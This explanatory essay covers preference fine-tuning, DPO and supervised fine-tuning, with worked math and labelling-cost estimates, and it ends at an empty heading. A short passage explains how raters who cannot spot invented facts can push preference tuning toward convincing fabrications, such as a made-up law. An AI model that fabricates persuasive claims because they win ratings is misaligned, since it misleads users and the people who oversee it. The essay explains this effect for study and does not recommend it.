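# Preference fine-tuning of language models and its cheaper substitutes: human ratings, written examples and existing datasets

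## How a text predictor becomes an assistant

Preference fine-tuning trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. Someone reads two responses to the same request and marks the better one, and the developer uses many thousands of these judgements to train the model to give the kind of response people prefer. This is one of the steps that turn a program for continuing text into an assistant like ChatGPT. Because collecting the judgements is laborious, developers have looked for substitutes. The obvious one is to train only on good answers, which people either write for the purpose or have already written for other reasons.

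A language model is a neural network that predicts text. In pretraining, the long first part of its training, it processes a huge amount of text from web pages, books, code and forum threads. At each point it predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one), and the training algorithm adjusts the network's internal numbers to make the correct token more likely. The result is called a base model. Fine-tuning is any further training of that model on a smaller, chosen set of data.

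### What a base model does with a question

Suppose somebody types this:

> My neighbour was rude to me again when I asked him to turn his music down. What should I do?

A base model continues the text. Such a passage would most likely appear on a forum, so the model may write more of the same post, adding that the writer has lived there six years and that her sister thinks she should move. This makes no sense as an answer. The model may instead list similar questions about barking dogs and parking spaces, which doesn't help her, or write a reply from a stranger who tells her to grow up, which is on topic but insulting. None of these is a mistake by the standard of pretraining, because forums are full of all three. Forums also contain good advice, so the same model might produce some on another run, but she can't rely on getting it.

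Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that to predict how a forum discussion continues, a model has to simulate the goals, writing styles and personalities of the people in it, including the unpleasant ones. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) compares base models with their fine-tuned versions as predictors of human behaviour, and the base model does better in almost every direct comparison. The average gap is small (an effect size of 0.11 for models tuned to follow instructions), but it appears across model families and sizes. But predicting what people do is different from telling a person in trouble what they need to hear.

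The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) shows how Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base continued the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It named George W. Bush, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law, plant breeders' rights and the calendar for 2009. A fine-tuned model of the same size, Tülu 3 405B, also named Bush and gave his dates in office, but its whole answer was two sentences long. In *From Tokens To Agents*, Barolo (2026) ran the base and tuned versions of a far smaller model, Ministral-3-3B, on the same prompt and found the same contrast. The base version treated the instruction as text to complete.

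Making the predictor bigger does not remove the problem. *LaMDA* (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, 2022) describes a family of Google dialogue models with 2 billion to 137 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network. Size alone improved conversation quality, but safety and factual grounding stayed far below human level until the researchers also fine-tuned the models.

A prompt alone can turn a text predictor into a rudimentary assistant. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) put fourteen invented conversations, about 4,600 words in all, before the user's request. The model was still only predicting text, but each conversation showed an assistant behaving well, so the most likely continuation was more good behaviour.

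That trick works because the helpful character is already present in the base model. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) offers more direct evidence. It identifies the direction in two fine-tuned models' internal activity that corresponds to behaving like an assistant. Pushing the matching base models along that direction shifted their descriptions of themselves towards helpful human types. So fine-tuning seems to build on a character that pretraining supplied, and to add details such as being an AI. Researchers disagree about how much has to be added and by what means.

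### What "sensible, helpful and respectful" ask for

The three words sound like plain good manners, but developers have had to turn them into instructions that a rater can apply.

The most basic test Thoppilan and colleagues apply to a response is whether it is sensible, meaning that it makes sense in context and contradicts nothing said earlier. Dull responses pass this test easily. They cite a program that answers every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "Ok", and it scores 70% on sensibleness, higher than some large dialogue models. They therefore also ask whether a response is specific to the conversation. "Neighbours can be difficult" is sensible but not specific, because it could answer almost any complaint about a neighbour.

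A helpful response makes progress on the user's problem. Askell and colleagues want the assistant to attempt the task clearly and concisely, ask relevant follow-up questions when information is missing, and suggest a better approach when the request is ill-informed. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) told the raters for OpenAI's InstructGPT to reward clear language, penalise rambling, and favour answers to the question the user meant to ask, even if it was badly worded (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*). For the neighbour prompt, a helpful answer would suggest something the user could do this week.

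To be "respectful", a reply must respect other people as well as the user, so one that pleases the user by insulting someone else still fails. Ouyang and colleagues' instructions list respect under harmlessness, where raters look for kindness and consideration towards other people and mark down abuse, threats and biased language.

That heading is one of the three that the field normally uses: helpful, honest and harmless. Askell and colleagues chose those words partly because they are easy to remember. The two lists overlap only partly. Sensibleness is a precondition of being helpful, and respect is one part of being harmless, which also includes refusing to help build a bomb and being careful with medical advice. Honesty has no counterpart in the everyday list, so a rater in a hurry would pass a courteous, well-organised reply on all three everyday counts even if it cited a non-existent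 national law against music after nine in the evening. Thoppilan and colleagues partly address this by counting a response as helpful only if the user has checked its information independently and found it correct. Ouyang and colleagues gave up on measuring honesty itself, because nobody could compare what the model wrote with what it "believed", and instead measured whether its statements were true.

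The criteria also conflict, so someone has to rank them. Raters put helpfulness first for InstructGPT's training data, but OpenAI told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first for the final evaluation. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Anthropic mostly let crowdworkers decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmless" meant. Either way, the model learns a particular group's working idea of a good answer.

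### Three kinds of training data

Here is how the neighbour's music might appear in each kind of dataset. The wording is illustrative.

| Kind of data | Prompt | What goes with it |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | My neighbour was rude to me again when I asked him to turn his music down. What should I do? | "Try him once more at a calm moment, when the music is off, and tell him which hours are the problem. If you'd rather not face him, write a short letter that sticks to the facts. Do you rent? A tenants' association may be able to help." |
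| Comparison | The same question | Response A: "Ignore him. If he keeps it up, report him." Response B: "That sounds wearing. Speak to him when you're both calm, and keep a note of dates and times in case you need it later." The rater's mark: B is better. |
| Existing dataset | A long Reddit post telling the whole story of the neighbour and his music | "TL;DR: Neighbour gets nasty whenever I ask him to turn his music down. How do I get through to him?" |

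A demonstration is a prompt paired with a response for the model to imitate. Someone who knows what a good response is has to write it. The advice in this demonstration follows the British government's page *Resolving neighbour disputes*, which recommends talking first, or writing a clear and factual letter if talking is too daunting. Training on demonstrations is called supervised fine-tuning, or SFT. It uses the same next-token prediction as pretraining, but on much more carefully chosen text.

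In a comparison, the model writes two responses, A and B, and the rater only marks which is better. A mark for B means that it is better than A, though it may still be bad advice. Lambert notes that the model can learn from the difference even when both responses are wrong. The mark also indicates that A is something to avoid, information that a demonstration doesn't contain.

An existing dataset consists of input-output pairs that people made for another purpose. For example, Reddit users write "TL;DR" ("too long; didn't read") before a short summary of their own post. *Don't Downvote A$$$$$$s!!* (2021) reports that every post on the advice forum r/relationships must include a TL;DR that sums up what the writer is asking. Such posts gave machine-learning researchers a large supply of texts with summaries attached. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets, distributes a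 collection of them with the full post as the prompt and the author's summary as the completion.

The output in the table's example, however, only shortens the user's question. *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization* (2023) reproduces a real post by someone who wants to surprise his girlfriend with roses, alongside a summary that asks how to find out whether she likes roses without her noticing. The summary is fine, but a model trained on thousands of such pairs would get better at condensing people's troubles and no better at advising on them. Existing data are cheap because someone else already had a use for them, but that use also shapes what a model learns from them.

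Some free, existing data contain judgements. Reddit users vote on comments, Stack Exchange users vote on answers, and Wikipedia editors undo vandalism. Askell and colleagues trained models on these judgements before training them on a smaller set of purpose-made comparisons, and found that the earlier training reduced the number of purpose-made comparisons needed. However, Reddit users may vote for a joke where a paid rater would choose a more helpful comment.

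### The order of the stages

People count the stages of training in different ways. Pretraining comes first, followed by fine-tuning, in which SFT usually precedes preference fine-tuning. Ouyang and colleagues describe "three steps", all of which come after pretraining. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on demonstrations, trained a separate model on comparisons to score responses, and then used those scores to train the fine-tuned model further. The last step is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the best-known form of preference fine-tuning. Many current models get another round of reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems, which Lambert counts as a separate method.

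SFT still typically comes before preference fine-tuning. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) follows a recent open recipe: SFT on 2.15 million conversations, then preference fine-tuning on 270,000 pairs of better and worse responses. A practical reason for this order is that SFT makes the responses worth comparing. A base model might continue a prompt with a list of questions about dogs one time and a stranger's insult the next, and choosing between them would waste a rater's time. After SFT, both candidates at least look like answers, so the rater's choice gives some information about quality. Most of the comparisons used for InstructGPT were between outputs of models that had already been through SFT.

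BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, describes SFT and RLHF as complementary stages rather than rival methods. A developer therefore usually has to decide whether to stop after SFT or also pay for the human judgements that RLHF requires.

### Judging is easier than writing

Comparisons are useful because most people can tell a good answer from a bad one far more easily than they can write a good one. Nearly anyone can see that reply B about the neighbour is kinder than reply A, though few could draft a tactful and accurate reply at the first attempt. Comparisons also avoid a problem with demonstrations. Most questions have many good answers, and BlueDot points out that SFT trains the model towards the one somebody happened to write, so it may penalise others that are just as good.

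Ease doesn't guarantee agreement. InstructGPT's raters, whom OpenAI had screened and trained, agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

Comparisons are expensive because someone has to be paid for every judgement, and a serious effort can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars or more. Good demonstrations are expensive too, so using them instead saves the most money when they already exist. Unlike demonstrations, comparisons also become outdated as the model changes. Developers prefer to collect them on on-policy data, which are responses sampled from the model in training or a recent version of it, because each model has its own tendencies and judgements of another model's responses may not correct them.

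For a while after ChatGPT appeared, many companies doubted that the extra stage of preference fine-tuning was worth the trouble. Lambert recalls a popular phrase of the time, "instruction tuning is enough for alignment", and thinks the evidence has since gone against it. The phrase was probably too sweeping, but it may be true of some qualities. A few good examples might be enough to teach a model to answer a question instead of extending it, while tact towards an absent neighbour, or willingness to tell a user that she is partly to blame, might need somebody to choose between pairs of answers many times over. The evidence on which qualities need such judgements is mixed, and it comes from the mathematics of the training methods, developers' records, controlled experiments, human votes between models, benchmark scores and tests of how models treat people.

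## What the training objectives reward

Training adjusts a language model to minimize a number called the loss. One way to find out what a training method can teach a model is therefore to work out which model would have the smallest loss. That model is different for supervised fine-tuning and preference fine-tuning, as a small invented example shows.

Suppose a developer has thousands of demonstrations of how to answer the question about the neighbour's music. In 70% of them, careful writers suggested a calm conversation and keeping a note of dates and times. In the other 30%, sloppy writers told her to ignore the neighbour. To simplify the arithmetic, treat all the careful answers as one response and all the sloppy ones as another.

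### The SFT loss

Let $x$ be a prompt and $y$ a response. The expression $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model produces $y$ when it receives $x$, and $\theta$ stands for the adjustable numbers inside the network. (The letter $\pi$ is short for "policy", a term from reinforcement learning, and has nothing to do with circles.) The SFT loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

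where $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over the demonstrations in the dataset $\mathcal{D}$, and the logarithm is the natural one. A demonstration to which the model gives probability 1 adds nothing to the loss. One with probability 1/2 adds 0.69, and one with probability 1/100 adds 4.6. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the prompt and the tokens before it. The logarithm turns that product into a sum, so every token contributes its own share of the loss.

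If the model gives the careful answer with probability $q$, its SFT loss is $-0.7\ln q - 0.3\ln(1-q)$. This loss is smallest at $q = 0.7$, where it equals 0.61, so a perfectly trained SFT model reproduces the 70/30 mixture. A model that gave the careful answer 95.5% of the time would serve the user better, but its loss on these data would be 0.96, so more SFT would make it give the careful answer less often.

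The developer can partly avoid this problem when the model is in use by always taking the most likely next token instead of drawing one at random. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, did this with all the models in their final evaluation because it worked better than random drawing. In the example, it would produce the careful answer every time, but only because careful writers are in the majority. If they had written 45% of the demonstrations, it would produce the sloppy answer every time.

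### Turning comparisons into a score

Preference fine-tuning starts from pairs in which a rater has marked a winner, $y_w$, and a loser, $y_l$. The usual way to get from such marks to a score is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that each response has a hidden score $r(x,y)$, and that the chance of one response beating another depends on the gap between their scores:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma(\Delta), \qquad \Delta = r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)$$

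The sign $\succ$ means "is better than, according to the rater", and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If two responses have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred.

The Bradley-Terry formula comes from an older theory of how people choose. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, derive it by assuming that a person perceives each option's true score plus a random error and picks the one whose score seems higher. The formula follows if the errors have a bell-like distribution called the Gumbel distribution. Researchers used such models to describe how people tell similar sensations apart and choose between means of transport long before anyone applied them to chatbots.

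If raters prefer the careful answer to the sloppy one 9 times in 10, the gap between the two answers' scores must be $\ln(0.9/0.1) = \ln 9$, or about 2.2.

A reward model estimates these scores for responses that nobody has judged. Stiennon and colleagues built theirs from a model that had already been through SFT, adding a final layer that outputs a single number. They trained it with this loss:

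$$\mathcal{L}_{R}(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[\log \sigma(\Delta_\phi)\big], \qquad \Delta_\phi = r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)$$

Here $\phi$ stands for the reward model's adjustable numbers, and $\mathcal{D}$ is now a set of comparisons. The loss is small when the winner scores well above the loser. It depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding 100 to the score of every response to a prompt would not change it. Stiennon and colleagues therefore had to choose a zero point, and they set it so that the summaries written by Reddit users scored 0 on average.

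### The KL penalty and the best possible model

The next step is to train the language model to produce responses with high scores, but with a restraint. In Stiennon and colleagues' version, the full reward for a response is

$$R(x,y) = r_\phi(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, normally the model as it stood after SFT, and $\beta$ is a positive number that sets the strength of the restraint. If training has made a response twice as likely as it was under the reference model, the penalty for that response is $0.69\beta$. Averaged over the model's own responses, the penalty equals $\beta$ times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. It is zero only when the two are identical. The whole objective is therefore

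$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\,y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

Unlike the SFT loss, this objective is an average over responses that the model itself writes. Because responses are made of discrete tokens, the score's gradient can't be backpropagated through them to the model's weights, so developers use reinforcement learning. The model writes a response, the reward model scores it, and the algorithm makes that response more or less likely. Stiennon and colleagues explain that the KL penalty discourages the model from settling on one answer and keeps its responses similar to those on which the reward model was trained. A high score may mean little for responses that are very different from those. They also measured how quality changes when the model is trained too strongly to raise its score.

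The objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The best model, $\pi^*$, gives each response a probability equal to the reference model's probability times $e^{r/\beta}$, divided by $Z(x)$, the sum of these products over all responses, so that the probabilities add up to 1. To prove this, note that for any prompt the objective equals $\beta\log Z(x) - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi^*)$. Training can't change the first term, and a KL divergence is never negative, so the objective is highest when the divergence is zero, which happens only when $\pi_\theta = \pi^*$.

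If the careful answer to the neighbour question scores $\ln 9$ and the sloppy one scores 0, then starting from the 70/30 model with $\beta = 1$ gives the careful answer a weight of $0.7 \times 9 = 6.3$ and the sloppy one a weight of 0.3. The careful share is therefore $6.3/6.6$, or 95.5%. Halving $\beta$ squares the factor of 9, raising it to 81.

| Training | Factor in favour of the careful answer | Careful answers |
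|---|---|---|
| SFT only | none | 70% |
| Preference fine-tuning, β = 2 | 3 | 87.5% |
| Preference fine-tuning, β = 1 | 9 | 95.5% |
| Preference fine-tuning, β = 0.5 | 81 | 99.5% |

The penalty keeps the share below 100%. At $\beta = 1$, a model that was always careful would score 2.20 on average and have a penalty of 0.36, leaving 1.84. The 95.5% model scores only 2.10 on average, but its penalty is 0.21, leaving a higher total of 1.89.

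### From there to DPO

The exact solution is hard to use directly, since $Z(x)$ is a sum over every response the model could possibly write. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to avoid computing it. Taking logarithms of the solution and rearranging gives the score in terms of the best model:

$$r(x,y) = \beta\big[\log\pi^*(y\mid x) - \log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x) + \log Z(x)\big]$$

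The awkward term $\beta\log Z(x)$ is the same for every response to a given prompt. Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between two scores, so the term cancels. What remains, with the model in training in place of $\pi^*$, is a score that comes from the language model itself:

$$s_\theta(x,y) = \beta\big[\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

Putting this score into the reward-model loss gives the DPO loss:

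$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[\log\sigma\big(s_\theta(x,y_w) - s_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

This is the reward-model loss, except that the score is now how much more likely training has made a response. The developer doesn't need a separate reward model or new samples during training. In the example at $\beta = 1$, the score difference for the 95.5% model is $\ln(0.955/0.7) - \ln(0.045/0.3)$. Apart from rounding, this equals $\ln 9$, which matches the raters' 9 in 10.

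Each DPO update makes the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely, and the update is larger when the model ranks the two the wrong way round. If raters prefer the careful answer in nine pairs out of ten, the updates balance at the optimum because those nine pairs each have a weight of 0.1 and the tenth, which favours the other answer, has a weight of 0.9. Rafailov and colleagues found that a simpler version without these weights could cause the model to degenerate.

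However, the loss depends only on the gap between the two scores. Training can therefore make both responses less likely, as long as the losing one falls further, and the lost probability then goes to responses that no rater has seen. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) includes the recurring complaint that DPO can favour responses unlike those in its data.

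### Where imitation falls short

The 70/30 result already contains one argument against SFT, which is that it copies bad examples along with good ones. Rafailov and colleagues make the point with a misconception that half of all people believe. A model should know about the misconception, but nobody wants it to assert the misconception in half its answers. This is really an objection to the data, and a developer who can recognise the bad demonstrations can delete them. Existing datasets are more exposed to it than purpose-written ones, because their authors were not trying to meet anyone's standard. (Whether even accurate demonstrations teach a model to guess, when they contain facts it doesn't know, is a question for experiments.)

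The SFT loss doesn't distinguish serious errors from trivial ones. Stiennon and colleagues contrast making up a fact with choosing the wrong synonym. Suppose a demonstration contains the sentence "You should not confront him when he has been drinking". If the model is evenly split between "not" and "confront" after "You should", the loss for that token is 0.69. The loss is the same if the model is evenly split between "drinking" and "boozing" at the end of the sentence, but only the first split could get somebody hurt. A rater comparing two finished answers will notice a missing "not" but may overlook the choice of verb.

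SFT also has no direct way to mark a response as bad. Zeng and colleagues give the example of a student who asks how to reply to a professor about a late assignment. The demonstration used for SFT is a polite apology with a new date. A comparison adds a rejected answer, which tells the student to say they were busy and that professors have to deal with it. Training on the apology alone makes the rude answer less likely, since probabilities must add up to 1, but it also makes other polite answers less likely.

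The lack of negative examples does make SFT more stable, though. The logarithm of a probability can fall without limit, so an algorithm that simply lowers the probability of bad responses can keep lowering it until the model collapses. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) treats removing the negative examples as a straightforward cure, and describes SFT as the stable method that results. Preference fine-tuning keeps the negative examples, so it needs extra mechanisms to control their effect, including the KL penalty and DPO's weights.

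The last common argument concerns drift. During SFT the model predicts each token after text that a person wrote, but in use it continues its own text, including any mistakes. *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares this to a known weakness of robots that learn by copying. Their small errors lead them into situations the demonstrator never met, where they make larger errors. If a model had a 99% chance of staying on track at each token, and never recovered after leaving it, 37% of its 100-token answers would stay on track to the end. Reinforcement learning should help because it scores answers that the model wrote itself, including those with mistakes.

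In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) question whether this holds for language models. They point out that the usual argument relies on the learner seeing its errors and practising how to recover from them, whereas a language model ordinarily can't go back and delete a word. That weakens the claim that the model learns to recover, though it may still learn to avoid the first mistake.

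### Keeping the SFT loss and changing the data

Most of these objections apply to SFT on whatever demonstrations are available. A developer can keep the SFT loss and choose the data more carefully. The simplest way is best-of-N sampling, in which the model writes N responses to a prompt, a person or an automated scorer rates them, and the developer keeps only the best one. The developer can show that response to the user, or collect many of them as demonstrations for another round of SFT, which is called rejection sampling.

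If the 70/30 model writes two answers to each prompt, both are careful 49% of the time and only one is careful 42% of the time. If a rater keeps one answer from each pair, and picks the careful one from a mixed pair 9 times in 10, careful answers make up $0.49 + 0.42 \times 0.9$, or 86.8%, of the answers kept. SFT on those answers reproduces that share, and a second round of the same procedure raises it to 96%. This is slightly above what preference fine-tuning reaches at $\beta = 1$, even though both rounds use only the SFT loss.

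Recent theory explains why this works by treating SFT as a special case of reinforcement learning. *On the Generalization of SFT* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) rewrites an SFT update as if the model had sampled its own responses. A sampled response gets a reward of 1 if it matches the demonstration word for word and 0 otherwise, and the update is then multiplied by $1/\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$. A demonstration with a one-in-a-thousand chance under the model therefore gets a weight of 1,000. This makes plain SFT's reward extremely strict, since a good paraphrase of the demonstration gets 0, the same as a bad response. *GFT* (2026) derives the same formula and calls it a degenerate form of reinforcement learning.

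Wu and colleagues think the large weights on unlikely responses make SFT overfit, so they cancel these weights by multiplying each token's loss by the token's own probability. This one-line code change raised the average accuracy of a small model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, on five mathematics benchmarks from 15.9% to 31.6%, while ordinary SFT on the same data reached only 18.0%. But the new loss still doesn't measure the quality of answers. In the two-answer example, it pushes the model all the way to the careful answer because most of the demonstrations are careful, and it would push the model just as hard towards the sloppy answer if most were sloppy.

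Filtering does change the reward. Once only approved responses remain in the data, the implied reward is 1 for approval and 0 for rejection. Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, prove a relation between SFT on such data and the share of the model's responses that would pass the filter, $J(\theta)$:

$$J(\theta) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\big[R(y)\,\log\pi_\theta(y)\big] + \text{constant}$$

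Here $\mu$ is the source of the data, which may be a person or a model, and $R(y)$ is 1 if the response passes and 0 otherwise. Apart from the constant and a scale factor, the right-hand side is the SFT objective on the filtered data, so SFT raises a lower bound on the success rate. The proof applies the inequality $z \ge 1 + \log z$ to the ratio between the model's probability for a response and the source's. The two sides are equal only when the ratio is 1, so the bound becomes looser as the model moves away from the source.

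This is one reason that a single round of filtering recovers only part of the gain and that fresh samples help. The match is closer still when the approved responses come from the current model. *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* (2025) shows that SFT on the current model's own valid outputs gives the same update, apart from its size, as REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement-learning algorithm. If 30 outputs in 100 are valid, the reinforcement-learning step is 0.3 times the SFT step. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) reports supporting experiments, in which SFT transfers to new problems much better when it has as many correct model-written solutions to learn from as reinforcement learning does.

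Filtered SFT still requires a judgement about which responses are good. A program can easily check the answer to a mathematics problem, but not whether advice about a neighbour is tactful. In the best-of-two example, the rater makes the same comparison that a DPO dataset would require, and the developer then discards the rejected answer and the information in it. Deleting sloppy demonstrations and keeping only Reddit posts with many upvotes also depend on human judgement. The success of filtered SFT is good evidence that the SFT loss is adequate for many purposes, but it doesn't show that a developer can do without human preferences.

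Training a separate reward model can help, even though RLHF and DPO use the same comparisons. Swamy and colleagues prove that the two methods reach the same solution under ideal conditions, including a reward model and a language model that can represent exactly the same set of scores. In a test on Reddit summaries, they started from a model that had been through SFT, sampled 25 summaries per post, ranked them with a reward model, and ran DPO on the best and worst. As judged by GPT-4o, the resulting model beat one trained with ordinary DPO on the original human comparisons, even though the reward model had learned from those same comparisons and people had supplied no new ones.

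Their preferred explanation is that a model that judges text well is simpler than one that writes it well, so it can be learned from fewer examples. Once the reward model has learned a simple rule, training only has to consider language models that do well by that rule. As evidence, a reward model much smaller than the language model picked the best of N summaries almost as well as a reward model of the same size as the language model. They had ruled out or weakened five other explanations, but they don't claim to have proved this one.

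### What comparisons leave out

If preference fine-tuning and filtered SFT both depend on judgements, the limits of those judgements apply to both. For example, pairwise comparisons are only relative. A reward model trained on them still has an arbitrary zero point, so even a high score can't show that an answer is good.

The Bradley-Terry model infers the gap between two answers' rewards from how often raters agree on which is better, not from how much better it is. If nine raters in ten prefer the answer without a clumsy sentence, the gap is $\ln 9$. If only six in ten prefer the answer without a dangerous piece of advice, because the danger is harder to notice, the gap is $\ln 1.5$, less than a fifth as large. Training on comparisons can therefore penalize a trivial error more than a serious one when the trivial error is easier to see.

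Raters can't reward accuracy if they can't detect it. Suppose a model cites a real law in 70% of its answers and an invented one in 30%. If raters can't tell which is which, they split evenly, the gap is zero, and training doesn't change the proportions. If the invented law sounds more convincing and raters prefer it 60% of the time, preference fine-tuning reduces the share of real laws to 61% at $\beta = 1$ and to 51% at $\beta = 0.5$. Stiennon and colleagues describe something similar in an earlier OpenAI project, which produced summaries that its hired raters liked but its researchers thought fairly poor. In response, they gave their own raters detailed instructions and regular feedback, and checked agreement throughout.

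Preference fine-tuning also reweights what the reference model already produces. The exact solution multiplies each reference probability by a factor, so a response with probability zero stays at zero. A response with probability one in a million, and the same $\ln 9$ advantage over its rivals, rises only to about nine in a million at $\beta = 1$. In theory, a much smaller $\beta$ would make that response common, but reinforcement learning can't reward a response the model never writes, and DPO can't learn from one that is missing from its pairs.

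Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025), in *Balancing the Budget*, ran into this limit with school mathematics problems. Their base model often answered in a single word or phrase. When they ran DPO directly on it with 10,000 comparisons, it began to show some of its working but didn't learn the required step-by-step format, and its accuracy hardly improved. They solved most of the problem by first spending a tenth of the same budget on demonstrations. Reducing $\beta$ helped slightly, as the formula predicts. This is a strong argument for SFT as a first stage, because demonstrations can introduce a kind of answer that the model would rarely give, and comparisons can then make it more frequent.

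Finally, Zeng and colleagues explain that representing preferences by a single score requires them to be consistent, so that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Each rater's preferences may be consistent even when the group's are not. Suppose a third of raters rank three answers A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Then the group prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, each by two to one, and the best-fitting Bradley-Terry model gives all three the same score. Swamy and colleagues concede in a footnote that the model's assumptions are unreasonable once a developer pools many raters, but they still use it, as nearly everyone does.

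Even when the group's ranking is consistent, the score doesn't show who disagreed or why. Suppose 60% of raters always prefer the advice to talk to the neighbour in person, and 40% always prefer the advice to write him a letter, perhaps because they have had a frightening neighbour. The reward model learns a gap of $\ln 1.5$, the same as if every rater slightly preferred talking. If the language model recommends each option equally often before preference tuning, the ideal tuned model recommends talking 60% of the time at $\beta = 1$ and 98% of the time at $\beta = 0.1$, the baseline in Raghavendra and colleagues' tests of this setting. SFT on advice written by the same people would keep the letter in 40% of answers, which may be better when a question has two good answers.

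## What developers' records show about cost and practice

Filtered demonstrations and comparisons both require somebody to judge what a good answer is, so a developer choosing between them needs to know what that judgement costs. Published prices for a single comparison range from under a cent to over ten dollars, depending mostly on who does the judging and partly on how much they have to read.

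### The price of one judgement

*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2024) estimates that choosing the better of two summaries of a Reddit post costs $0.67 when a person does it and $0.06 when GPT-4 does. The human figure uses Google Cloud's 2023 list price for annotation, about 11 cents per 50 words, and an average of 304 words for a post and its two summaries. The GPT-4 figure uses OpenAI's list price of 3 cents per thousand tokens read and 6 cents per thousand written, and assumes that the model reads 830 tokens and writes 61 tokens of reasoning. The model does this twice, with the summaries in opposite order, because language models tend to favour an answer for its position.

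Both figures are calculated from price lists and assume a short text. Conversations take longer to read. In the comparisons that Meta collected for its Llama 2 chat model in 2023, the dialogue and the two candidate replies came to about 1,000 tokens, or roughly 775 words. At Google's rate, a comparison of that length would cost $1.70.

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which describes a family of reward models, estimates that fewer than 20 trained annotators produced 2,000 to 3,000 comparisons a week over about nine months. It puts each comparison at ten seconds to five minutes of work and $0.10 to $0.70. If the five-minute comparisons were the ones that cost $0.70, each annotator cost $8.40 an hour for that work.

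Lambert estimates that in 2026 a human comparison costs at least $1, and sometimes more than $10, while AI feedback costs less than a cent. Human prices vary widely because comparing two jokes may take only a glance, while comparing two proofs may require close reading. The price of AI feedback has fallen at least sixfold since Lee and colleagues calculated it, while the cost of human labour has stayed about the same.

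Prices for demonstrations are harder to find. Raghavendra and colleagues use $0.50 to $1 for a human-written example, a figure they take from *Dynabench* (Kiela and colleagues, 2021), a paper on building test sets. But that price is for very short exercises, in which a worker reads a sentence and writes another that follows from it, contradicts it or does neither. Writing an assistant's answer takes more work. If someone needs ten minutes to write tactful advice about a noisy neighbour and earns $20 an hour, the demonstration costs $3.33, not counting the cost of checking it.

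*Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs* (2026) also states that good demonstrations typically cost more than preference labels. When a language model produces both, a demonstration costs only roughly one to two times as much as a label.

Either kind of data costs far more than the computing needed to train on it, at least for small models. Raghavendra and colleagues rented a graphics processor for $1.75 an hour and fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on 10,000 examples in about an hour, which comes to less than 0.02 cents per example. (They report an even lower figure, apparently because of a division error.) Writing an example for 50 cents therefore costs nearly 3,000 times as much as training on it.

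### From one judgement to a dataset

OpenAI collected 64,832 comparisons for the Reddit summary project that Stiennon and colleagues describe. The cost of collecting that many would vary widely depending on which published price is used.

| Price of one comparison | What the price covers | Cost of 64,832 |
|---|---|---|
| $0.01 | AI feedback in 2026, upper limit (Lambert) | about $650 |
| $0.06 | AI label at GPT-4's list price (Lee and colleagues) | about $3,900 |
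| $0.67 | Human rater at Google Cloud's 2023 list price (Lee and colleagues) | about $43,000 |
| $1 | Human rater in 2026, low end (Lambert) | about $65,000 |
| $10 | Human rater in 2026, high end (Lambert) | about $648,000 |

These totals cover only part of a project's cost. Lee and colleagues note that theirs exclude annotator training, experts' higher pay and the work of setting up a language model as a labeller. Raters often disagree, and having three people judge every pair would triple the human totals. Researchers also have to write the instructions, read samples and answer raters' questions. Two engineers who spend three months on this could easily cost more than $43,000. When AI labels cost $650, staff time is nearly the whole expense.

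### Buying comparisons from a vendor

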